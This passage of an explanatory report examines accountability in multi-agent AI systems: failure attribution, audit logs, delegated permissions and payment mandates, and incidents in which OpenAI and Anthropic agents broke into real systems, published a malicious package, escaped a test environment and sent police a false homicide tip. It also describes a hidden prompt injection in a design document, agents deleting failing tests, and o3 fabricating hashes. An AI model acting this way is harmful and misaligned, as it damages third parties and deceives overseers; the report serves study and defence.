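| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | 220, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | The same 220, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | 184 from 2025 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | 300 with inserted errors (89 of them for the agent figure) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

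Complete records nearly doubled the share of steps that the judge identified. Removing the agents' inputs reduced accuracy more than removing the description of the system. Even with complete records, the judge missed the exact step in about seven cases out of ten. It was also given the correct answer to each task, and without those answers its step accuracy fell to 26.1%. Reid and colleagues describe both missing records and hard-to-find steps as record-keeping problems. These results suggest that better records solve the first problem but only reduce the second.

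### Reading a record and rerunning it

A finished record can show that the agents found an empty file and then searched for four days, but not whether they would have searched anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim about causes needs an experiment. The investigator restores the system to a saved moment, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the agents continue. For the AI Village, that would mean going back to o3's request, replacing Sonnet's file with the answer "I can't find a list", and rerunning the following days several times.

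Restoring a system exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies matched the saved data, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data did not include the position of the random number generator, and once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched the original run. The differences did not change the final result in their test, so they may not always matter. But an investigator who compares restored copies only with each other would not notice them. Rerunning the AI Village would be even harder, because human visitors and live websites were part of it.

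When Chen and colleagues let a judge rerun parts of the failed runs to check its diagnoses, it identified the exact step that caused the failure in 33.3% of cases, up from 30.3%. That is a modest gain for the effort of keeping every system restartable.

### Agents that copy their peers

Causal attribution assumes that a faulty agent would be faulty elsewhere too, or at least that replacing it would help. That assumption may be wrong if the agent's behaviour depends on the agents around it. Reid and colleagues cite research that found a substantial conformity bias in a range of frontier models, which shift towards the answer other agents seem to agree on, even when it is wrong. Bad conduct might spread in a similar way. Suppose several coding agents have to make a program pass its tests, and one deletes a test that keeps failing. If the system accepts this, the other agents may see the change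 in the shared code and start deleting tests too.

A log would identify each agent that deleted a test. But if the firm replaced one of them with a fresh copy and left the others in place, the copy might soon delete tests too. The firm needs to find the first deletion and ask why the system accepted it.

Agents can also inherit each other's errors without copying any behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which agents fix a series of software bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each started from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier agents. Inherited problems accounted for 48% of the later failures, so a manager who always blamed the agent that failed would have been wrong about half the time.

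### What a usable record holds

To answer both of Reid and colleagues' questions, each record entry needs to identify the agent instance, the principal, the instruction received, the authority used, the action and the result. It needs to identify the instance, meaning the particular running copy, because a firm may run twenty copies of the same agent at once.

In the following hypothetical log, the company's invoice agents pay $4,800 to Harlow Ltd, which is not an approved supplier.

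| Time | Agent instance | Principal | Instruction received | Authority used | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | orchestrator-7 | Finance director | From the finance director: "Pay this week's invoices, approved suppliers only" | Assign tasks | Tells checker-3 to compare invoice 5512 with its purchase order | Message delivered |
| 09:00:05 | checker-3 | Finance director | From orchestrator-7: "Compare invoice 5512 with its purchase order" | Read invoices and orders | Compares the two documents | Both say $4,800 |
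| 09:00:09 | orchestrator-7 | Finance director | From checker-3: "Amounts match" | Assign tasks | Tells payer-2 to pay invoice 5512 | Message delivered |
| 09:00:11 | payer-2 | Finance director | From orchestrator-7: "Pay invoice 5512" | Pay up to $5,000 per invoice | Sends $4,800 to Harlow Ltd | Bank accepts the payment |

The instructions column shows that "approved suppliers only" reached the orchestrator and went no further. Without that column, this would look like a normal payment. Both sub-agents did what they were told. The orchestrator could have prevented the payment at 09:00:02 by asking for a supplier check, or at 09:00:09 by passing on the condition. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the earlier entry would be to blame. The authority column shows another weakness, that payer-2 could pay anybody. If the orchestrator had passed on only the power to pay approved suppliers, the payment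 would have failed.

Software outside the agents should write these entries, because an agent's own report of what it did may be wrong, as with o3's hashes for missing files. Chen and colleagues used a small program that sat between the agents and the model and copied every request, response and tool result, without changing the agents. Reid and colleagues would also log how each agent interpreted what it received. This helps locate where a fabrication began, but like the "confession" of PocketOS's agent, it is only a clue.

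In the AI Village, an entry for Sonnet's file would have recorded, roughly, an instruction to look up a list, the creation of a file, and an empty file as the result. An agent that checked the entry could have seen that nobody had exported anything. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest labelling each shared file with who created it and the evidence they used.

Firms say they want such records. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance, and 76.1% rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical. In interviews, governance specialists also asked for a record of the permissions that were active when an agent made a decision. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software. The survey also does not show what the executives' firms actually record.

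### Naming an owner in advance

A firm could avoid much of this work by deciding beforehand who answers for each system. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability to roles, such as the system's owner, so that it does not depend on finding one decisive agent afterwards. If the finance director answers for all the invoice agents, the board can ask the director for an explanation before it knows whether the orchestrator or payer-2 was at fault. This also works for the 120 laptops, where no single agent was decisive. It gives the person responsible a reason to improve the system before anything goes wrong.

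Having a clear owner is the best available answer to who must explain a failure, but the owner still has to find out what to repair. The AI Village had a clear owner from the start, yet its organisers had to work out that o3 was the source of so much false information before they could remove it. If they had removed Sonnet instead, they would have lost what Tekofsky calls the Village's reliable baseline.

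Ownership also means little when one person owns too many agents to oversee. Elsayed and Jones report that some companies have thousands of agents, many built by employees without technical training, and that people in charge struggle to oversee them all. If one manager were named as the owner of every agent, that manager could be blamed for a failure without having been able to prevent it. Thompson rejected a similar answer, in which the person at the top is responsible regardless of what they did or knew.

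When the agents have different owners, it matters again which agent caused the failure. If purchasing owns the checker and accounts owns the payer, each department can say that the other's agent should have caught Harlow Ltd. Somebody then has to read the log to find out which agent failed, unless the departments have agreed in advance to share all losses equally. Under that agreement, neither department would gain the full benefit of improving its own agent.

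That reading does not have to be right every time to guide repairs. Zhang and colleagues found that their three methods often identified the wrong agent in a single run, but in one system all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. An owner with a few dozen failures can use such a count to decide which agent to fix first, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which department or supplier should bear a particular loss.

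## Google DeepMind's delegation proposal: limiting authority as it passes between agents

The last agent in the Harlow Ltd payment log could pay anybody because the orchestrator had passed on the task without the limit to approved suppliers. In February 2026, Tomašev and two colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework meant to prevent such losses. They want whoever delegates a task to settle, before the work starts, what authority goes with it and who is accountable for the result.

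The framework is a design proposal with no reported experiments. Other researchers have built and tested some of the mechanisms it describes, mainly those that limit an agent's permissions.

### How reversibility and verifiability set the controls

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that should affect how an agent delegates it. Of these, verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility have the clearest effect on the controls.

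An agent doing routine, reversible work can hold standing permissions. For high-stakes work, it should receive each permission only when needed and only for the duration of the task, in some cases after a person approves it. If a reversible task fails, an orchestrator can automatically reassign it to another agent, but the orchestrator should stop the work or call a person if the failed task is critical and irreversible.

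Verifiability determines whether to delegate a task at all. Under a rule called contract-first decomposition, an orchestrator may hand over a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If nobody can, it splits the task further until each part is checkable. Combining the two characteristics gives roughly these controls:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Standing permission and automatic retries, for example for code that has tests | Smaller parts or an expert reviewer, for example for a draft market study |
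| Irreversible | Narrow, temporary permission and a check before the action, for example for paying an invoice | A person's approval, for example for sending a settlement offer |

A task that is split into parts can still go wrong even if every part passes its check. When three purchasing agents each ordered the 40 laptops that their company needed, each order was correct on its own, but the company ended up ordering 80 too many.

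### Liability firebreaks

In a long delegation chain, the person who gave the first instruction cannot reasonably inspect every subcontractor down the line. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

Suppose a company's agent hires a travel firm's agent to arrange a conference, and the travel firm's agent hires a third firm's agent to book the hotel. If the travel firm has accepted full liability and the hotel is booked for the wrong week, the company can claim its whole loss from the travel firm, whether or not the travel firm can recover anything from the third firm.

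An AI agent has no assets or legal standing of its own, so the firm that operates it would have to accept the liability. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents put down a deposit, which they lose if they fail. Their sample bid includes a 50-cent bond on a $5 job. The numbers are only an illustration, but a cheap job can cause a loss far above its price, and that bond would cover 0.1% of a $500 loss. Having agents stop and ask instead sends more requests to people who may already have too many to examine.

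### Why a longer chain can mean less judgement

People who accept someone's authority carry out a range of instructions without thinking hard about them. Management theorists call this range the zone of indifference. According to Tomašev and colleagues, safety training and system instructions set this zone for an AI agent, which carries out any request that does not clearly break a rule.

For example, a sales director tells agent A to get customers to renew their contracts by the end of the month. A tells B to remind everyone whose contract is about to expire, and B gives C a list of addresses to email every day until each customer replies. No instruction breaks a rule, but one customer on the list is in a legal dispute with the company and should not be getting daily emails. The director would have known about the dispute, but C has only the addresses.

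Agents in a chain often run on the same model, so they are likely to miss the same problems. Each handover can also leave the next agent with less information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an orchestrator that gives a sub-agent only part of the user's task. A longer chain is therefore probably less likely to catch a bad request than a series of independent checks would be. If three agents each had an independent 20% chance of questioning the request, at least one would do so about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

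Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request is permitted but ambiguous enough that they should challenge it or refer it to a person. Current models may not be good at this. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's automated check let through most of the actions that went too far until the researchers stated the missing limit. Agents that challenge too often would train people to approve requests without reading them, so the framework reserves interruptions for uncertain or high-stakes work.

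### When A relies on B to watch C

If agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, A may be unable to watch C directly. A has no agreement with C, and B's operator may not want to reveal its supplier. Under the framework, B monitors C and sends A a cryptographically signed report, such as "Sub-task 2 completed, quality score: 0.87". A checks B's ability to monitor, which an outside body might certify.

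The signature proves that B issued the report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true. B answers to A for C's work, so B's operator has a reason to hide C's failures. B can also pass on errors through carelessness. Suppose C gets 10 tasks in 100 wrong. If B catches 8 of them, 2 wrong results reach A. If B signs everything without checking, all 10 reach A, and the signatures are valid in either case.

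A could detect this by inspecting a random sample of the results B has approved. In a sample of 30, A should expect about three errors if B signs everything and fewer than one if B checks properly. However, this requires access to C's work, which B's operator may refuse. Certification also describes B only as it was when it was tested. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) warns that an operator could build up an agent's reputation and then secretly replace the model behind it. The paper proposes tying an agent's identity to its model, its measured behaviour and a responsible person.

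### A sub-agent's permissions as a subset

Authority attenuation is the rule that each handover passes on only the part of the authority that the subtask needs. It does not depend on anyone's report, because software can compare the two sets of permissions. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, writes the rule as a set of conditions, which in simplified form are:

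permissions(sub-agent) ⊆ permissions(delegator)

spending cap(sub-agent) ≤ remaining budget(delegator)

expiry(sub-agent) ≤ expiry(delegator)

The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of", so the sub-agent may have any or all of its delegator's permissions, but no others. If every handover meets these conditions, no agent can hold more authority than the first grant, however long the chain. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this step by step along the chain, assuming that software verifies the credential at every handover.

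Suppose an office manager lets an orchestrator buy printer supplies, and the orchestrator creates a sub-agent to buy toner.

| | Orchestrator's grant | Toner agent's grant | Toner order that the software refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | $500 | $300 | One for $320 |
| Approved suppliers | Ames, Birch, Corley | Ames, Birch | One from Corley, although the orchestrator could buy there |
| Expiry | Friday, 5 p.m. | Wednesday, 5 p.m. | One on Thursday |

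If the orchestrator tried to add a fourth supplier, Dunn, to the toner agent's list, the software would refuse the handover. In a similar example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), an orchestrator tries to let a formatting agent send a confidential contract to an outside web address, and the system rejects the grant before the sub-agent receives any work. If the job requires buying from Dunn, the orchestrator has to get a new grant from someone entitled to give it.

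The software that enforces the limits should also calculate them. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), infrastructure outside the agents gives each sub-agent only the authority that its delegator has and its own role allows. It also caps the number of irreversible effects in a session. Narrowing authority this way would have prevented the token in the PocketOS case from being used to delete a volume.

Limits in dollars and dates are easy to compare, but many permissions are written in words. Permission to read one customer's case is clearly narrower than permission to read all support records. But whether "reply to complaints" is narrower than "manage customer relations" depends on the firm, which has to define which permissions are narrower than others before any software can enforce that order.

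### How obedient sub-agents can overspend together

Suppose the orchestrator also creates a paper agent with a $300 cap. Each sub-agent's cap is below the orchestrator's $500 cap, so both grants pass the check, but together the two agents can spend $600. Ten such agents could spend $3,000 without any of them exceeding its own limit.

The orchestrator could divide the money, with $300 for toner and $200 for paper. This is safe even if the agents cannot communicate, but it can block orders that the whole budget would cover. If the paper costs $120 and the toner $350, the software blocks the toner order even though the total of $470 is within the budget.

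A shared budget avoids this by having each agent reserve money in one ledger before it pays. The ledger has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, or both agents could see $500 at the same moment and spend $300 each. An agent that loses contact with the ledger has to stop buying. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that this trade-off is unavoidable, because agents that cannot communicate risk spending the same money twice if it is available to all of them.

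Dividing the money can also fail when a confirmation goes missing. In Zhu and Wang's example, two workers are each allowed one payment. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends one too, but the reply never arrives, so the controlling software declares A dead and returns its allowance to the budget as unused. B spends that allowance on a second payment, and then A's original payment completes, so three payments go out when only two were permitted.

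Their remedy keeps uncertain money reserved until there is proof of what happened to it. The ledger always satisfies

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = total granted

where "in transit" means moving from one agent to another. A missing reply moves A's allowance to "uncertain", and no amount of waiting makes it available again. This prevents the third payment, but the money may be stuck for good if nobody can establish whether the payment went through.

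### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler (a program that translates code) that was allowed to write to the folder holding a company's billing records. A user who had no access to those records told the compiler to save some output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

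An AI agent becomes a confused deputy when it obeys an instruction hidden in something it reads. If the toner agent follows an instruction on a web page to order from Birch twice, it still uses a genuine credential, and both orders may fall within its limits. Attenuation limits the damage to what the toner agent is allowed to do, but it does not identify where the instruction came from.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, June 2026) works through a case with coding agents. A developer called Alice delegates to a planning agent, which permits one sub-agent to read documents and another to change code. A design document contains a hidden instruction to push the code to the live system. The reading agent cannot obey because it has no permission to change code. It could still repeat the instruction in its summary, and the planner might then ask the coding agent to carry it out. The coding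 agent's permission would be valid and traceable to Alice. Separating the agents removes the direct route for the attack, but somebody still has to check what one agent tells another.

### Checking permission again at each step

A permission may become invalid during a task. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, therefore checks the whole chain from the acting agent back to the first grant. At every handover it checks the signature, the limits and whether anyone has withdrawn the permission, and it never relies on an earlier result.

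Ibrahim and Li of Huawei get a similar effect with a central record of who has delegated to whom. An agent may use a document only if, at that moment, a person has access to it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations connects that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. They prove that an agent cannot gain access without all three. If Alice withdraws her delegation to the planner, the planner's sub-agents lose access too, unless another valid chain connects them to a person with access.

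The proof does not establish that each grant is narrower than the previous one, because Ibrahim and Li leave the ordering of permissions to whoever designs the policy. They also assume that every agent consults the same trusted system. That is realistic inside one firm, but Tomašev and colleagues envisage agents from many companies bidding for work from strangers. Reid and colleagues point out that a firm can no longer govern the whole system alone once other organisations' agents take part. The firm can cut off another company's agent from the firm's own systems, but may not be able to stop it.

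Withdrawing a permission prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the office manager withdraws the toner agent's permission after it has paid but before it has given a delivery address, the supplier has the money but doesn't know where to send the toner. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that cancel permissions along the whole chain when an agent's reputation suddenly drops or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. A false alarm could leave many tasks half finished at once.

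If an orchestrator crashes, its sub-agents can become orphans, which keep working with nobody to report to. Under Ibrahim and Li's design, an orphan would keep its access until the delegation or its session expired or somebody removed either one. One remedy is a lease, a permission that lapses unless the orchestrator keeps renewing it. With a 60-second lease, an orphan that makes a payment every two seconds could make at most about 30 more payments after the crash. With a permission that lasts a day, it could make 43,200, unless a spending cap stopped it first. If leases are very short, however, a brief fault in the renewal system would stop every agent.

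The AOS proposal recommends short-lived grants and live checks for high-risk permissions. It would also record the longest acceptable delay between withdrawing a permission and the withdrawal taking effect.

### Signed mandates in Google's payment protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, puts limits like the office manager's into signed permissions that shops and payment companies can check. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls these permissions "mandates". A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. A user who will be away signs open mandates that state limits, and the agent later signs closed mandates for a specific purchase. An earlier version of AP2 had an "intent mandate" for the user's conditions and a "cart mandate" for the final purchase.

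To buy toner this way, the office manager would approve the limits on a screen that no language model controls. The agent would then choose the goods, and the supplier would sign the order. The agent would sign closed mandates for that order and present them with the open ones. The supplier would check the items, and the company that provides the payment credential would check the amount and the payee. The agent could not raise its own spending limit, because changing the open mandate would invalidate the office manager's signature.

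AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes limits such as approved payees, a range for each payment, a total budget and a schedule for repeat purchases. Its sample checkout mandate lets an agent buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop, and expires an hour after it is issued.

To prevent double spending, an agent that has presented an open mandate may not present another until it receives a rejection. This is cautious, since the agent has to wait if a confirmation is lost. But the rule depends on the shopping agent to follow it, and the same specification treats that agent as a potential attacker. According to the documentation, checking a total budget requires a record of earlier payments, so someone other than the agent must keep it.

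The current AP2 specification covers passing a mandate from a person to a shopping agent, but not from one shopping agent to another, so it has no standard way to stop the toner and paper agents from overspending together. Tomašev and colleagues, who reviewed the version available in February 2026, added that the protocol could not verify whether the work was done well, hold payment until delivery or take money back afterwards.

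### What exists and what is only proposed

Permission checks are the best-tested part of this approach. Ibrahim and Li added their agent rules to artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds. In the largest test, the average check took 2.2 times as long as without the agent rules, because a minority of checks were much slower. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a report that another system, tested on 5,400 generated delegation chains, needed about 0.22 milliseconds per handover. A language model usually takes seconds to plan a step, so the checks are unlikely to be too slow to use.

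These tests did not measure whether the checks reduce harm when agents do real work. Zhu and Wang have also tested their method only in the laboratory. They combined proofs with an automated search for sequences of events that would break the budget, and deliberately crashed a small two-process system. The problem does occur in practice, though, and they cite research that documented 63 budget overruns in production systems.

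AP2 has a published specification and working sample code, but it has seen little use so far. In July 2026, *AP2*, a guide by the software vendor Lumar, described the protocol's adoption as "early pilots" with a flat trend. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, took over the protocol's development in April 2026.

Other parts of the DeepMind framework remain proposals, including liability firebreaks, signed reports on other agents' work, and markets in which agents bid for tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that even the principles recent designs share, such as narrowing permissions at each handover, come from a small number of early sources and are not yet a settled consensus.

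### Permission and good judgement

A bad purchase could pass every check described here. Suppose that on Tuesday the toner agent spends $280 at Birch on cartridges that do not fit the office printer. The supplier is approved, the price is below the cap, the permission has not expired and all the signatures are valid.

The office manager could prevent this by listing the exact cartridge in the mandate, but would then have done most of the choosing. A looser mandate, such as "toner for the office printer", delegates the choice, and the payment software cannot check whether that choice is good. The DeepMind framework requires every result to be checkable, which could help if the orchestrator had to compare the cartridge's model number with the printer's before the order went out. Someone has to think of that check in advance, and such checks are much harder to write for tasks like choosing a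 supplier or answering a complaint.

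## The Medicare portal and the false police tip: agent actions detected or reported months later

Some harmful agent actions don't come to light in ordinary use, the way a wrongly ordered cartridge does when somebody tries to fit it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July a model from Anthropic sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. Both companies took weeks to recognise what had happened, and the organisations affected heard about it nearly twelve weeks after the event.

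### What the two agents did

The OpenAI agent was an internal test model that lacked the safety measures of the company's public products. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the agent's task was to work out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare statistics service run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said that its models had also accessed, without permission, websites of the institute, Victoria's health department and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales.

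In the Philadelphia case, which involved no break-in, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website contained no description, and submitted the tip anonymously. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

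### Five dates for each incident

"When did they find out?" can refer to several moments, so the table separates the action, the first recorded trace of it, the company's recognition that something had gone wrong, its notice to the affected party, and publication.

| | Medicare portal (Australian Eastern time) | Philadelphia tip (local time) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | June 19, about 4 to 5 a.m. | July 18, 11:27 p.m. |
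| First recorded trace | Not public; OpenAI's record of the run presumably dates from June 19 | July 18, the date on the tip itself |
| Recognition by the company | By August 12; exact day not public | September 28 |
| Notice to the affected party | September 10, 2:42 a.m. | October 7 according to the police, October 8 according to Anthropic |
| Publication | By September 24, by the prime minister; September 28 by OpenAI | October 9 |

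The Medicare dates come mostly from government emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) presents them in chronological order. Other accounts date the breach to June 18, which was the US date at the time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from the breach to OpenAI's email, but it uses the US date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. The gap is 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone.

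The Philadelphia dates come from Anthropic and from the police statement reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The two accounts may differ by a day on when the police were notified because Anthropic alerted them on October 7 and met with them the next day.

The total delays were almost the same, 83 days and 81, but detection took up more of the second. OpenAI took up to 54 days to recognise the breach and then at least 29 more to tell Services Australia, so faster notice would have reached the agency about a month sooner. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and about nine more to tell the police.

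OpenAI says it waited 29 days because it wanted to finish its investigation and give each agency a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It notified the New South Wales bureau only on September 18 and the Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24, when the Medicare breach was already in the news.

The Australian government also added delays. OpenAI emailed a public address for reporting security problems, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, just before a weekend, and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the weakness nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

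Notice can be much quicker. On July 24, 2026, Anthropic identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. It contacted the organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Disclosure was slower at OpenAI, which confirmed that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the employees are right, the company had already recognised the problem and needed only to decide to disclose it.

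### Actual harm and official responses

The direct harm in both cases was small. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, or that it deleted anything. Stanciuc, writing after OpenAI's fuller account of September 28, reports that the agent took login credentials. Either OpenAI revised its finding or one of the two descriptions is wrong.

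The delay created a risk, though, because anyone else who discovered the weakness the agent had found in a government server could have used it. Services Australia was still confirming and fixing the weakness on September 14, 87 days after the breach. OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 of those days.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). He called the incident unacceptable but said its direct effects were minor. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee, and the company admitted that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia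 hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

In Philadelphia the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Officials have not explained why, so another false tip might not be filtered out. If the Philadelphia tip had reached detectives, they could have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist, and nobody could have corrected them until October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They also objected that a company's system had affected the city's without the city's knowledge.

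### Why a harmful action can look normal

The tip went unnoticed partly because the model used the form as any member of the public could. Access controls are designed to detect unauthorized access, and a public form requires no authorization. Similarly, at the New South Wales bureau, a model used valid login details, which a server normally accepts.

Both systems also kept working normally. Knight Capital's router, by contrast, produced an enormous trading position, and PocketOS's customers lost their bookings. The Medicare website kept answering queries after the agent had left, and the police form worked as designed, so a monitoring system that watches for crashes, error messages or unusual load would probably have found nothing unusual in either case.

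The effects also occurred outside the company whose agent caused them. Anthropic had a transcript showing that its model had invented a tip, but a reader would still have had to realise that the form was real and that somebody might act on it. The police had only the tip and could not tell that it came from a language model with no knowledge of the case, and neither side had a reason to contact the other.

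Finally, no person was waiting for the result. A manager who asks an agent to book a hotel will look at the booking, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was producing example tasks in an automated test, and OpenAI's agent was working in one of an enormous number of training and evaluation runs. If a run's purpose is to produce a score or training data, somebody might never read what the agent did and notice that it was odd.

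How quickly people notice an agent's action depends on whether they use the affected data. PocketOS's founder noticed the loss of his database within minutes. Copying a file is harder to notice because the original stays in place, and a false record looks like any other record. But a deletion might also go unnoticed for months if the agent removed an old archive or a rarely tested backup. Someone would notice a false entry in a payroll file on payday.

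This also changes the purpose of early detection. At Knight, each minute mattered because the router was still trading, and the exposure window ended when it stopped. The agents in these two cases had probably finished within hours at most, so finding their actions sooner would not have stopped them, but it would have let the people affected repair a server or discard a tip before relying on it.

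### How the companies found the incidents

Neither company detected its agent's actions as they happened, nor did the victims report them. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then searched the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found the Australian cases. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to a later Fortune article.

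OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to do its own search. It reviewed 141,006 security test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. These six runs made up the three incidents. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Detection was faster in one incident, in which the model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's security system removed the package after roughly an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

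The search was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used AI agents to decide which transcripts to examine, and the agents missed a set that also involved internet access. Staff found the missed set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

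Anthropic published that result on September 9 and found the false tip on September 28. The tip doesn't contradict the result, since Anthropic considers it much less severe than a break-in. But a search of old records for break-ins will tend to miss a politely worded lie on a public form, unless someone has thought to look for that kind of action too.

Such searches also work only if the firm has kept its records. A firm that deletes its agents' logs after 30 days could not have found either incident this way, because OpenAI may have taken 54 days to find its incident and Anthropic took 72.

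Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, sorts the newly found cases into four categories: running commands on other people's servers, submitting sensitive forms, reaching restricted or paid data, and getting around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies and briefed the White House. It describes the real-world impact as minimal. It thinks the model behind the police tip was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. That is plausible, but the model's intent would have made no difference to a detective who received the tip.

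Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has moved some public tests offline and is transferring its internal agents to centrally managed systems. It has also built tools that blocked all the described cases in testing, but this is weaker assurance than it seems because Anthropic already knew about those cases when it built the tools.

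OpenAI has promised a taskforce of outside Australian experts, which is due to propose better incident-reporting rules before the end of 2026. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Kwon also told parliament about stronger internal security measures. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's centre for AI standards, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification. Outsiders know about most of these incidents only because the companies searched their own records and chose to publish what they found.

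### Comparison with human intruders

Dwell time is the security industry's term for how long an intruder stays in a network before the victim finds out. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives a global median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Services Australia learned of its intruder after 84 days, six times that median, counting to when staff opened the email.

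The comparison with Mandiant's median is unfair in several ways. The median covers many cases, while these two incidents are known partly because their delays made news. It also includes ransomware attackers, who reveal themselves to demand money. For 2024, Mandiant reported a median of 5 days when the attacker told the victim, 10 when the victim found the intrusion itself and 26 when another outsider told the victim. The Services Australia case is closest to the last group, but its 84 days were more than three times that group's median. Dwell time also usually means that the intruder still has access, whereas OpenAI found no sign that its agent had kept any. The Philadelphia tip has no dwell time, since nobody entered the police department's network.

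In one respect, the comparison makes the AI companies look better than they should. Human intruders hide and erase their traces, but OpenAI and Anthropic ran the agents themselves and had their transcripts from the start, so they could have found the actions without the kind of investigation that Mandiant does.

### Reporting deadlines and when each clock starts

Several laws set deadlines for reporting incidents. The table gives their position in December 2026.

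| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | When the clock starts | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the personal data, to its data protection authority | 72 hours | When it becomes aware of a personal data breach | Since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system, to a national authority | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents | When it becomes aware of the serious incident | Little practical effect yet |
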